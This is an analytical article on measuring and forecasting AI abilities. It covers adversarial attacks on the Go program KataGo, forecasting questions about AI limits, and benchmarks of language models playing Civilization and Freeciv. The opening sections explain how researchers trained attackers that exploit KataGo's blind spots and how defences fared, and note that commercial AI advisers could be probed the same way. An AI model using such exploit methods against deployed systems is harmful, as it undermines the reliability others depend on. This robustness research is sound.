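### The attacks on KataGo

Lee Sedol's only win against AlphaGo came in the fourth game, after a move that Google gave a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. IT Brew (2025) reports that DeepMind's team searched for a bug and found none. Ioannis Antonoglou, a member of the team, told the publication that the "bug" was Lee's ingenuity. Later research found a weakness in Go programs that opponents could exploit repeatedly, whereas this single loss could have been a fluke.

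In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, which trains much as AlphaZero did. They trained an attacking program in games against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as the attacker improved. The attacker could feed positions into KataGo's network to see how KataGo would respond, but it could not inspect the weights.

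The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played without search. After the researchers blocked that trick, a second attacker found a better one, which was to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surround and capture the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

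With 4,096 steps of search per move, KataGo was already much stronger than the best humans, but the second attacker beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it used ten million steps per move, which would take over an hour on good home hardware.

The attacker was a poor Go player that lost to human amateurs, yet it beat KataGo, which could beat professionals, so no single rating scale could rank all of them. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a very large head start.

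KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. This stopped the original attacker, but Wang and colleagues trained that attacker further, and it began winning again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested later versions of that defence and two others. One alternated between training an attacker and training a defender, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The table shows how well ring attacks worked after further training.

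| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more of this training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. One newly trained attacker beat the nine-round defender in 81% of games at 512 steps of search but in only 4% at 4,096. Each defender also learned to handle the particular attacks it had trained against, but it did not learn the general idea, which Tseng and colleagues say people can easily teach to novices. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have a reason to explore such positions.

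These results show that KataGo can play very well on average and still have a weakness that a beginner would not have. This matters for strategy because real rivals look for weaknesses. But finding this one took a lot of practice. Training the ring attacker took the equivalent of about six years on one graphics processor, and although KataGo had been public since 2019, the researchers knew of no one who had exploited the flaw before. A general rarely gets to fight thousands of trial battles against an exact copy of the enemy. If a company sells the same AI adviser to everyone, though, its customers' rivals can study it for as long as they like.

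A language model that has not learned *Civilization* through self-play may avoid this cause, but Tseng and colleagues note that language models also fail badly on inputs designed to mislead them. The built-in opponents in *Civilization* do not study the player, so a model could beat them 50 times in a row without exposing such a flaw. A tougher test would give experienced players the records of the model's past games and pay them for each win against it.

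## The case for asking what AI will not be able to do, and its difficulties

Forecasters who answer the least-impressive-task question choose the task themselves and commit to an answer before they know the result. A game, by contrast, shows what an AI can do on the day of the test, and people argue afterwards about whether the game was a good choice.

### The panel that fell silent

When Yudkowsky asked the panel of AI researchers his question, nobody answered at first. Two panelists eventually did, but they sounded much less sure than they had about the distant future.

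One panelist named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas, which use pronouns to test common sense. For example, in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the reader has to work out that "it" means the trophy. AI systems were then getting 50% to 60% of these right, and the panelist felt quite confident that no technique would reach 80% or 90% within two years.

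Yudkowsky concluded that most people who confidently said AGI was far away had no model of progress, since anyone whose model was good enough for ten-year predictions should have had two-year ones ready. He suspected they were estimating how long it would take to build AGI with their current tools. Experts usually argue that AGI is distant because they don't know how to build it, their own work is laborious and today's systems still seem stupid. Yudkowsky thinks all of that could still be true shortly before a breakthrough.

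Yudkowsky's inference does not establish when advanced AI will arrive. People who said powered flight was decades away were right for a long time, but he argues that the same belief felt just as reasonable when flight was two years away. If the panelists had no model, they could not know that AGI was distant, but their ignorance is not evidence that it was near.

The silence is also weaker evidence than Yudkowsky suggests. Finding the *least* impressive task means comparing many candidates, which is hard to do on the spot. People can also be confident that a hard task is out of reach without knowing where the limit lies, as a doctor can be sure that a patient with a broken leg won't run a marathon next month without knowing which day the patient will first manage the stairs. The panelists also had little reason to answer, since they risked embarrassment if they were wrong and would soon be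 forgotten if they were right. Demis Hassabis was in the room too, and Yudkowsky jokes that DeepMind would have gone and done any task they named that was too easy.

Yudkowsky does credit most of the panel with knowing their field well enough to see how unpredictable its near future was. On that reading, the panelists were silent because they were starting to think about the question. This suggests that they had talked about the next few decades without first working out their views on the next two years, which is a milder criticism than saying they had no model.

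### A formal version of the question

Let I(t) be the impressiveness of a task t, H the time allowed and c the confidence required. The forecaster's answer is:

the task t with the lowest I(t) for which P(no AI does t within H) ≥ c

On the panel, the time horizon H was two years and the required confidence c was "very confident", which could mean 90% to one person and 99% to another. Raising c makes the answer a more impressive task, because there are fewer tasks that people can be that sure AI won't do. Lengthening H has the same effect, because AI has more time to improve.

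A forecaster can find an answer by starting with a task well out of reach and making it less impressive until their confidence that AI will not be able to do it is about to drop below c. Tsvi, a writer on AI risk who doubts that AGI is close, describes doing this in the comments on his essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. His example was an AI that matches current language models after training on much less human data. He first thought of 1,000 or 10,000 times less, then lowered this to 300 to get nearer the limit of what he still felt fairly confident about. He would not have been very surprised by a factor of 20.

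An answer like this shows which weaknesses the forecaster expects AI to keep. Tsvi's answer concerns the amount of data that models need, so a company that trusted his judgement might avoid relying on AI where examples are scarce. The faster a forecaster expects AI to improve on every front, the more impressive the task they have to name. Someone who can't name any task, even after time to think, has no view of the next two years that could be proved wrong.

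The probability in the formula should include the forecaster's doubts about their own theory, which are easy to leave out. In the 2025 discussion *Oh no, OpenAI hasn't been meaningfully advancing the frontier*, one participant asked another for the easiest problem they were 95% confident AI would not solve by the end of the year. The answers included playing games like *Pokémon* competently without training for them, and no longer falling for a whole class of trick questions, such as how many r's are in "strawberry".

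The forecaster then corrected the figure to 76%. The forecaster had reached 95% by assuming that a pessimistic theory of AI progress was right, but gave that theory only an 80% chance (0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76). AI might also fail at the tasks if the theory was wrong. Another participant guessed a 20% chance of failure in that case, which adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and brings the total to 80%. Both figures fall below the 95% standard, so a proper answer would have been a more impressive task.

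Correctly identifying AI's weakest point every two years would still be poor evidence that AI will progress slowly overall. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with Tsvi, the AI researcher Abram Demski argued that language models need only keep improving at the abilities that speed up AI research. Their other abilities could lag behind and catch up later. An audience member objected that Demski could suggest a fix for each shortcoming Tsvi named, but that there would probably be others nobody had named yet. Demski replied that researchers who miss a shortcoming can try again.

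### The most impressive thing with a 5% chance

A companion question asks what AI might be able to do. Before OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in 2023, the forum thread *What's the Most Impressive Thing That GPT-4 Could Plausibly Do?* asked for the most impressive thing that GPT-4 had about a 5% chance of being able to do. If a task seemed more likely than that, participants were to make it more impressive until the chance fell to 5%.

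One participant gave GPT-4 at least a 50% chance of being accurate enough to teach new skills to people studying on their own. The participant gave it a 10% to 20% chance of being able to work as a middling professional tutor in most undergraduate subjects, and a 5% chance of being able to do that and also give useful advice on graduate-level research questions.

The two questions are most informative together. Suppose AI's abilities formed a ladder, so that an AI able to reach one rung could do everything below it. The forecaster would be unsure only about X, the highest rung it will reach. The chance that it does a task would then be:

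P(AI does t) = P(X ≥ I(t))

On a ladder, this chance can only fall as tasks become more impressive, so it passes 5% at a single point. The least impressive task with a 95% chance of staying undone is just above that point, and the most impressive task with a 5% chance of success is just below it, so the two questions have practically the same answer.

A gap between the answers therefore means that the forecaster thinks AI has a real chance at something *more* impressive than a task it will almost certainly fail. The wider the gap, the more uneven the forecaster expects AI's abilities to be. One participant in *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do*, a 2022 thread, gave both kinds of prediction in one answer. They were roughly 85% confident that GPT-4 would be unable to recognize a picture made of typed characters, but would not have been surprised if it helped produce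 a new scientific insight that ended up in a published paper.

The comparison works only if both questions concern the same system and deadline, and if "impressive" means the same thing in each. The companion thread defined it as economically useful, as good as a human expert or "jaw-droppingly creative". It gave reversing a long text as an example of a task that would be surprising but not impressive. If a forecaster takes "least impressive" to mean easiest for a child and "most impressive" to mean most profitable, the gap between the two answers could come partly from judging them on different scales.

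### Nostalgebraist's objection

The blogger nostalgebraist considered answering the GPT-4 question in late 2022 but decided against it. In *gpt-4 prediction*, nostalgebraist argues that language models gain abilities in an unpredictable order that has little apparent relation to how hard the tasks seem. GPT-3 had to be larger to learn fairly simple arithmetic than to become a highly skilled translator. It also couldn't understand Morse code.

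Nostalgebraist called the exercise of naming the least impressive task GPT-4 would fail at "frivolous, at best". Morse code looked like a safe answer, since it is unimpressive and no earlier version had managed it, but nostalgebraist expected models to learn it at some size and had no reason to think GPT-4 would be too small. The guess could have been right only by luck, and getting it wrong would have revealed nothing about GPT-4 or the forecaster.

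Later research suggests the order is less random than this. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models from four families on 91 simple tasks at intervals during training, and recorded when each model first passed a fixed level of accuracy on each task. Models reached that level in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. Copying text came first, and multi-step arithmetic was among the later skills. In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", came no earlier than the simpler tasks it was built from.

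These models were small, with at most 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The agreement also fell substantially when Liu and colleagues measured each model against its own best score instead of a fixed level. A stable order may help a forecaster guess which ability comes next, but not whether it will come within two years.

A stable order also doesn't show that the difficulty people perceive is a good guide. Two studies of word puzzles provide more direct evidence. In *The Shared Word* (2026), models generally did better on the Dutch puzzle items that more people solved. Aya Expanse 32B solved 47% of the items that all three human judgments got right and 18% of those that all three got wrong. But the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three got wrong.

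Tasks that are easy for people but hard for models help the forecaster more. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) covers puzzles in which the solver must find words that meet spelling rules. People found "loll" 83% of the time, but models found it only 2% of the time. "Data" and "papa" were also easy for people and hard for models, although the models plainly knew the words.

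How hard a task seems to people is therefore a rough guide to how hard it is for AI, with large exceptions, and forecasters must look for those exceptions to answer the least-impressive-task question. Looking at what several current models fail at would probably help them more than relying on their own sense of difficulty. In the spelling study, the difficulty of puzzles was more similar between models than between any model and people, although the study measured the two kinds of similarity differently.

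Nostalgebraist is right that one guess about Morse code reveals almost nothing. Twenty such guesses with probabilities attached would reveal something about the forecaster's calibration, even if every task were trivial. Nostalgebraist did predict that GPT-4 would not be very useful for at least a year after its commercial release, and suggested OpenAI's forecast of dramatic revenue growth as a check. Usefulness matters far more than Morse code but is much harder to define, and nostalgebraist deliberately left the definition loose.

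### What counts as impressive

People have no agreed scale of impressiveness, but one substitute is to measure what a task demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, scientific knowledge and understanding other people's minds. Each runs from 0 to a top category of 5 or more. A language model rated 16,108 test questions on these scales, and the researchers used the ratings to profile the abilities of 15 language models.

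Suppose an AI has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four of the scales. It should fail a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the AI has only 2. Zhou and colleagues found that comparisons of this kind predicted success on new tasks better than the black-box methods they tested.

One scale, *volume*, covers tasks that are hard only because they are long. Ten easy additions, marked right only if all ten are correct, are harder than one but require no more mathematical skill. One prediction about GPT-4 in the 2022 thread involved a task of this type, adding up all the letters on a 500-word page, with A counting as 1, B as 2 and so on. Failure at this task might only mean that small errors had accumulated.

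With 18 scales, however, there may be no single least impressive task. One candidate may demand little knowledge but a lot of reasoning, and another the reverse. Ranking them requires deciding how much each demand counts, which brings back the original disagreement. A forecaster could instead name several tasks, each the least demanding in a different way. That answer would be longer but would give more information about AI's weak points.

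### Missing tools and missing hands

A model can fail at a task for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. One participant in the GPT-4 thread was 90% sure that the model would get the current date wrong. Another named brushing a person's teeth safely, because a model that handles only text and images has no arms. A third was more than 99% certain that GPT-4 would not run at a reasonable speed on a home gaming computer.

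All three answers may satisfy the formula, but they mostly describe the equipment around the model. Giving the model a clock would solve the first problem without making it more intelligent. This is why participants in the thread were asked to state their assumptions about the model. A good answer would also list the tools the model can use.

Yudkowsky's version avoids much of the difficulty because it covers every AI system, using any technique. If a system lacks only a clock or a calculator, somebody will probably add one within two years. Hardware is still a problem, since a robot unloading a dishwasher may drop plates because of poor software or poor grippers. A person could check which by operating the same robot by remote control. If the person can put the dishes away and the AI cannot, the problem is the software.

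A bad prompt can also make a model look incapable. In an earlier thread, *What will GPT-4 be incapable of*, one participant asked how anyone could know they had found the right prompt. The reply cited limits that no prompt could remove. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) at a time and was unreliable at multiplying two-digit numbers, so it could not do someone's taxes. One success refutes a prediction that an AI will be unable to do a task, but without a known limit like these, a few failures do little to confirm it. Confirming it takes a serious effort to make the AI succeed.

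### Tasks that resist a clear test

Precise resolution criteria can leave out what the forecaster cares about. Tsvi doubts that language models understand things deeply, but finds it frustrating to turn that doubt into a specific task. Suppose he predicts that no AI trained on far less data will match today's models, and someone then trains a small model on the internal signals of a large one. The small model may meet the written criteria, but only because the large one has already learned from all the data. If Tsvi objects, he expects people to accuse him of "moving the goal posts".

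He adds that developers train models on short, clear tasks that are easy to mark. Forecasters can also most easily write resolution criteria for those tasks, so the format may steer people away from AI's real weaknesses. Courts decide what a defendant intended without a precise test, and Tsvi thinks people should likewise be free to say that an AI does not understand something.

One of Tsvi's critics replied that he would persuade more people if he named tasks that AI would fail at, with results an outsider could judge. This seems right if the aim is to settle a disagreement, because a forecaster who can reject every success after the fact has not ruled anything out. But Tsvi's worry is a good reason to write down in advance which shortcuts would not count.

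Another way to deal with vague tasks is to appoint judges. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, the AI sceptic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage set out a bet on ten tasks, with a panel of judges to decide the result. Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses if AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. As a pure gamble, the bet is worthwhile for Brundage only if he thinks the chance of at least eight successes is above 20,000 ÷ 22,000, or about 91%.

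The stakes express "very confident" as a number, and with ten tasks, a single odd one affects the result less. But the tasks come from Marcus's proposed standards for AGI and for matching leading humans, so the bet is about the upper end of AI's abilities. It would not show the least impressive task that either bettor expects AI to fail.

### The selection problem

Even a forecaster with no bias for or against AI will tend to be overconfident about the task they name. In a hypothetical example, a forecaster considers 20 tasks, each of which has a true 70% chance of staying undone for two years. The forecaster's estimate for each task is equally likely to be 50% or 90%, so the estimates are correct on average.

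About ten of the 20 tasks will look 90% safe to the forecaster. The chance that none will is 0.5^20, or about one in a million, so a forecaster asked for a task that is at least 90% safe can almost always name one. But any task they name has a true chance of staying undone of 70%, so they will be wrong 30% of the time instead of the 10% they expect.

The requirement to choose the *least* impressive task can make this worse. Suppose that each of the ten least impressive tasks really has a 60% chance of staying undone, but the forecaster estimates it at either 30% or 90%. At least one of the ten will almost certainly get the 90% estimate, and the forecaster will name the least impressive task that does. That answer will be wrong 40% of the time.

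Decision theorists call the general problem the *optimizer's curse*. Smith and Winkler's *The optimizer's curse* (2006) showed that when people choose the option with the highest estimated value, they should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if their estimates are unbiased. In their example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

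If people's answers to the least-impressive-task question turn out wrong more often than their stated confidence implies, that alone does not show that they underrate AI. A forecaster can reduce the problem by asking a second person to judge the chosen task without seeing the first estimate. In the original illustration, the second estimate would average the correct 70% if the two people's errors were independent, but two forecasters who had read the same articles might well make the same mistake.

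Recording a probability for each of the 20 tasks before choosing one would also help. On average, AI would do six of them, which matches the forecaster's average estimate that 70% would stay undone. The full list would show that the forecaster had no general bias against AI, which nobody could tell from the one task they named.

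## How well language models play Civilization

Language models can now finish a full game of *Civilization VI*, but they usually lose. In the main published test, four models from early 2026 won three of 23 games against the built-in opponents. Newer models have done far better at a simpler, related game, but they did it by writing a program that played for them.

### Early results on Freeciv

Freeciv is a simpler, free and open-source game that resembles the early *Civilization* titles. *CivRealm*, the 2024 environment in which neither kind of AI player made much progress, runs on it.

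The specialist was a neural network that learned by playing. It succeeded about 90% of the time at a few short exercises taken from the full game. In the full game, after more than two million training steps, it had mainly learned to raise its score by producing more and more units. Founding cities would have been a better long-term strategy, but it lowers a player's population, and therefore the score, in the short term.

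The language-model agents ran on GPT-3.5. In the first design, BaseLang, each unit had its own copy of the model, which saw only a 5-by-5 block of tiles. The second design, Mastaba, added an adviser that reviewed the whole empire at the start of every turn and sent suggestions to the other copies. Each design played 50 games. Mastaba grew much faster, but Freeciv sends pirates against any player whose score passes a threshold. Mastaba reached it sooner and couldn't defend itself, so in some games it was eliminated before the weaker BaseLang was. People learn to play reasonably well in about 23 hours, or at most four full games.

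In June 2026, Jin and colleagues returned to the same environment with SAGA, a scaffold for the newer model Doubao-Seed-1.8. CivRealm reports positions as coordinates, and language models can't reliably tell from these which enemy threatens which city. SAGA calculates the threat's distance and direction in ordinary code and gives them to the model in a short sentence. The model starts planning from a brief summary and requests details as needed.

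SAGA also makes the model write separate plans for different parts of the empire, so that it can change the military plan in response to an approaching army without cancelling a half-built library. Every six turns, the model reviews its progress and sets new goals, such as producing three settlers and two granaries within ten turns.

To compare scaffolds fairly, Jin and colleagues rebuilt Mastaba and four others around the same model. Each played ten games of up to 150 turns against two built-in opponents. SAGA's average score was 60.7, compared with 39.0 for Mastaba and 47.8 for the best of the others. Its lead over the two strongest rivals could be chance (p = 0.06 and p = 0.10), but its lead in buildings is clearer. It averaged 16.3 buildings, and no other scaffold averaged more than 7.5. Removing the tools for requesting details lowered SAGA's score to 30.9. Removing either the sentences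 about positions or the six-turn reviews lowered it to about 45.

These results show that a better scaffold helps a model develop its empire, but not that the model can win, because the games stopped at turn 150. SAGA still had some very bad games. In one, its main cities kept producing unneeded units instead of markets. In another, constant barbarian attacks made it so defensive that its research stalled.

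### Playing Civilization VI through text

The *Civilization VI* benchmark by Andrews and colleagues lets models play to the end of the game. It grew out of a side project of Wilkinson's. According to Wilkinson's blog post, the game's developers had left a debugging connection in the engine, and Wilkinson used it to build a set of tools over a weekend. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, helped write the tools and tested them by playing. Whenever it got stuck, Wilkinson and Claude Code built the missing tool.

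Of the 76 tools, 27 fetch information, 41 give orders and eight handle tasks such as ending the turn or saving. The game enforces its rules on every order, so a model can't move a unit too far or build something it hasn't unlocked.

Andrews and colleagues give an example from turn 87 of a possible 330, in a game where the agent leads Scythia. The agent first asks for an overview. The reply includes no map, but it shows that the agent has four cities, 156 gold and a score of 198, second to Babylon's 245. The agent then asks for its units and learns that a barbarian warrior is three tiles from an undefended settler. It orders a horse archer to shoot. The software predicts about 45 points of damage, and the shot does 47. After dealing with its other units, the agent ends the turn and writes in its diary that it plans to found a city on turn 89.

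Andrews and colleagues use the term *sensorium effect* for an agent's blindness to anything it does not ask about, such as the warrior in this example. The agent does receive some news it did not request, because the report at the end of each turn includes damaged units, city growth, completed production and threats near the player's cities, according to Wilkinson's guide to the software. That would help an agent notice an army, but not a rival who is close to winning through culture or religion.

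The playbook given to every model warns about this: "You only know what you explicitly query." It recommends having two cities by turn 40, three by turn 60 and four or five by turn 100. Every 20 turns, the model should check its diplomatic relations, the spread of religions and every player's progress towards all six kinds of victory. Andrews and colleagues refined this advice over ten games.

Of the 23 games, 19 used a scenario called Ground Control and four used one called Snowflake. A game counted only if it used the final version of the setup, ran to its end or to the turn limit, and left a complete record of tool calls.

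### Three wins in 23 games

The models played in April 2026. The table shows how often they won, and how many times they lost without checking any player's progress towards victory in the last 20 turns.

| Model | Games | Wins | Defeats without a late check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 3 of 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 1 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 0 | 4 of 8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 1 |

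All three wins came in Ground Control. If the 23 games are treated as one sample, the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 32%. The sample is even less useful for ranking the four models, because differences at least this large would turn up about half the time if all four were equally good (p = 0.53). Andrews and colleagues therefore call the test a pilot and advise against reading it as a ranking.

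They also tried 13 other measures that might separate the models. Most of these, including the number of cities and the final amount of gold, varied so much between games played by the same model that they were of little use for telling models apart. The clearest exception was how much of the map a model had explored by turn 100. Chen and colleagues deal with the shortage of wins and losses in the *Civilization V* benchmark by estimating each player's chance of victory throughout the game.

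More games would help, but at $31 to $229 each, even 23 games cost somewhere between about $700 and $5,300.

The models did not obviously fail at the start. By turn 100, Claude and GPT-5.4 averaged 4.67 cities and Gemini had four, which met the playbook's target. Kimi had three in its only game. Scores were close at turn 50 and spread out later. This fits the way advantages compound in the game, but the scores alone are not enough to identify the decisions that made the difference.

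### The fall of Toulouse

Wilkinson's best-known example of a late failure is the game that gave the blog post its title. By the middle of that game, the agent was close to a diplomatic victory, with the strongest trade network on the map and alliances along its borders.

Meanwhile, French culture had been spreading through the world's cities for about a hundred turns, bringing France closer to a cultural victory. By the time the agent noticed, it had no peaceful way to stop France, and its other countermeasures failed. On turn 305 it used two nuclear devices to destroy the French city of Toulouse. France still won, but by a different type of victory than the cultural one the agent was trying to prevent.

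In another game, the agent played as India and built an excellent science economy while France spread Catholicism across the map for 76 turns. The agent had a tool for tracking religions and had been told to use it.

Both stories are memorable, but Wilkinson chose them, so they can't show how common the problem is. Andrews and colleagues measured that in two ways. The first, the *Proactive Monitoring Rate*, is the share of tool calls that check the wider strategic situation:

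monitoring rate = strategic checks ÷ all calls except those for infrastructure

The models' rates ranged from 0.96% to 2.13%. At those rates, an agent that makes ten relevant calls per turn for 300 turns, or 3,000 in total, would make between 29 and 64 checks.

Even a model that followed the playbook perfectly might not score much higher than those percentages. The playbook recommends three checks every 20 turns, which would add up to 45 checks over the same game, or 1.5% of calls. The overall rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing a good player's rate.

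Under the playbook's schedule, the models should check progress towards victory every 20 turns, or 15 times in a 300-turn game. They averaged between 3.7 and 10.0 times per game, with 30 to 75 turns between checks. They also did not check more often towards the end, when a rival was most likely to be close to winning.

Andrews and colleagues counted a defeat as detectable if the victory-progress tool would have revealed the threat at least 20 turns before the game ended. All 20 defeats were detectable, and in eight the agent never used the tool during the last 20 turns.

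In the other 12 games, the agent checked and still lost. It may have noticed the threat too late, responded badly or been too weak to respond. A culture that has spread for a hundred turns is hard to stop in 20. More frequent checks would probably have helped in some games, but the record does not show how many defeats they would have prevented. The eight missed warnings are therefore good evidence that the models monitored poorly, but weaker evidence that this is why they lost.

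### Plans that the models did not carry out

The second measure uses the diary, in which the agent records its plans for the next five to ten turns. Andrews and colleagues used another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to list the specific plans in a sample of diary entries and judge whether the agent had carried out each one within ten turns. Plans that agents did not carry out include founding a second city, building science districts in new cities and checking progress towards victory.

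The scores were 48.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, 63.2% for GPT-5.4 and 65.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kimi's single game supplied too few plans for a score. The published figures fit the following formula, in which a partly completed plan earns half credit:

score = (completed plans + ½ × partly completed plans) ÷ all plans

With a limit of 20 turns instead of ten, the percentages for all models together correspond to 77 completed plans, 26 partly completed and 39 not carried out at all. Counting each partly completed plan as half gives a score of (77 + 13) ÷ 142, or 63.4%, compared with 57.7% for ten turns and 40.8% for five. Some plans were therefore only late, but more than a quarter had still not been started after 20 turns.

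An author independently labelled 50 of the plans and agreed with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 92% of them, so careless labelling probably doesn't explain much of the result. The sample is a bigger concern, because it covers 142 plans from 27 turns that the researchers did not select at random. Judging by the percentages, Gemini's score is based on only 19 plans. Claude also had the lowest score but the most wins, so these games don't show that carrying out more plans leads to more victories.

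Leaving a plan undone can be the right decision. If an enemy appears beside the site of a planned city, a good player will keep the settlers at home. A better version of the measure would distinguish plans the agent deliberately dropped from plans it forgot. It would also need a comparison with human players, who abandon many plans too.

### The model or the interface

These failures could come from the models or from the unusual way they have to play. The interface may be at fault because people get much of this information without having to ask for it, while a model must make a tool call and use some of its limited context for every check. Andrews and colleagues suggest that future software could force the model to check regularly or keep showing it a list of unfinished plans, but they have not yet tested either idea.

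A simple experiment would be to add every player's progress towards victory to the end-of-turn report every 20 turns. If the models then won many more games, their main problem would have been failing to notice that a rival was close to winning. If they kept losing, the problem would more likely be how they respond.

SAGA's results on Freeciv suggest that the scaffold matters a lot. Jin and colleagues repeated their comparison with GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model than Doubao-Seed-1.8. GPT-4o-mini averaged 51.2 over five games with SAGA, while Doubao-Seed-1.8 had averaged 47.8 with the best rival scaffold. Scores varied too much between games to show that GPT-4o-mini played better, but a good scaffold seems to have made up for most of the gap between the two models.

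Jin and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini play five games in a row on a map with few good places for cities, and gave it a written review after each one. Its score rose from 31 to 61 by the third game, then fell back to 35 by the fifth. The reviews were right that the model spent too much on soldiers and too little on research and buildings, but it did not reliably follow their advice. This looks like a fault in the model, since its instructions already contained the information it needed.

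The same argument applies to *Civilization VI*, where the playbook tells models when to check on their rivals, so Andrews and colleagues describe missed checks as departures from instructions rather than a lack of ability. But the playbook is worded fairly gently. Earlier versions had strict rules, such as spending any gold above 500 before ending the turn, which the researchers softened so that the models would behave more naturally. A model may therefore miss a check because it treats the instruction as optional or because it forgets it, and we can't tell from these games which mistake it made.

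The researchers say it was not practical to run the same games without the playbook, which would have shown how much it contributed to the three wins. In early runs with only the most basic software, just 21% of games reached a natural end, but those runs also lacked other parts of the final setup, so they don't show the effect of the playbook alone.

Two other comparisons are missing. One is with a simple script that follows the models' playbook, founding cities on schedule and checking on rivals every 20 turns. If the script won ten of 23 games, the models would be playing worse than if they had just followed their instructions. If it won none, the models' three wins would look more respectable.

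The other is a group of people who play through the same text tools. Wilkinson compares the models with someone looking at the normal screen, so both the player and the interface differ. If experienced players also forgot to ask about religion when they had only text, the main cause would be the interface, whereas if they quickly made a habit of asking, it would be the models.

The tools may also suit Claude models better than others, because Claude Code helped build and test them. The sample is far too small to show whether this affected the results.

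### Results with later models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since April 2026, but no comparable set of *Civilization VI* games with those models appears to have been published by early December. The closest evidence comes from *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026), in which later models had to write a program to play Freeciv instead of playing it themselves.

Each model started with a description of the game, a basic way to connect to it and an empty file for writing a program to play it. It received no sample code, strategy advice or deadline. The model could play test games, study what went wrong and rewrite its program any number of times. Once it stopped, or the researchers stopped it, the finished program played 16 new games without the model's help. To win, the program had to conquer the built-in opponents.

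| Model | Opponents' setting | Wins out of 16 for each program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Novice | 9, 15 and 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Easy, one opponent | 12, 16 and 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Normal, one opponent | Less than one on average (4.7%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Normal, one opponent | 16, 16 and 16 |

GPT-6 Astra's three programs won all 48 of their games on the hardest setting anyone attempted. Claude Fable 5's programs won fewer than one game in 20 on the same setting.

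Much of the work was experiment. In one session, five newly built groups of settlers disappeared during the opponents' turns. The model assumed that enemies were killing them and twice wrote code to provide escorts, but neither fix worked. It then found in the game's log that the game was disbanding the settlers because the cities could not feed them. The model changed its program to build settlers only when there was spare food, and confirmed that they survived.

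That was a good investigation, but the finished program won only two of its 16 games. One of GPT-5.6 Sol's sessions on the easy setting lasted about 190 hours and involved 50,000 tool calls, yet it produced the program that won no games. Solving one problem after another does not guarantee a program that plays well, because its parts also have to work together for a whole game.

Models also did little final testing. GPT-5.6 Sol ran a median of zero full-length tests per session on the exact program it submitted, and Claude Fable 5 ran a median of 1.5. A full game of Freeciv can take hours, which may partly explain this.

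GPT-6 Astra's perfect record came against a single opponent, so no third player could win while the other two fought. Huang and Xiao also tested the three programs under seven other conditions, where the programs won 221 of the 300 games that reached a result, or 74%. Counting the 36 unresolved games as losses would lower the win rate to 66%. The programs did worse mainly when there was a second opponent. *Civilization VI* has several opponents and more ways to win, so the perfect record doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra could master it.

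The result is still strong evidence that scores from April 2026 understate what AI can now do in games of this type. In one respect, it is also a cleaner test of the model than the *Civilization VI* benchmark, because the model had no playbook and had to work out a strategy from its existing knowledge and its own experiments.

Writing a program also keeps a model from forgetting to check on its rivals, because code that includes the check runs it every turn without using the model's attention. A model playing *Civilization VI* might monitor its rivals much better if it could write such a script. Whether that should count as playing the game depends on the purpose of the test. A company would be happy for an AI planner to automate its routine checks, but a researcher studying how well models keep track of a long task would want to forbid it.

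Other researchers are training models on the game itself. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) describes a Freeciv agent whose training relies on a judge that rates positions during play, so the agent gets feedback long before a game ends. To measure how good a position is, the researchers have the game's built-in players continue from it to the final turn several times and average the scores.

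Knowing how the game works may not be enough to play it well. *CivWorldBench* (2026) tested how well 11 language models could predict events in Freeciv and the effects of changing something in the game. It also had agents play with advice from the models. A model's skill at forecasting which things tend to occur together was not enough to tell whether its advice was useful. An earlier benchmark, ForecastBench-Sim, also asks models for forecasts about Freeciv.

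## What a score in a long strategy game measures

The result of a game of *Civilization*, recorded as a win or a loss, carries at most one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. With eight equally good players it carries about half a bit, because any given player will probably lose. A tester would typically need about 170 such games to show that a player wins 20% of them rather than the 12.5% expected by chance.

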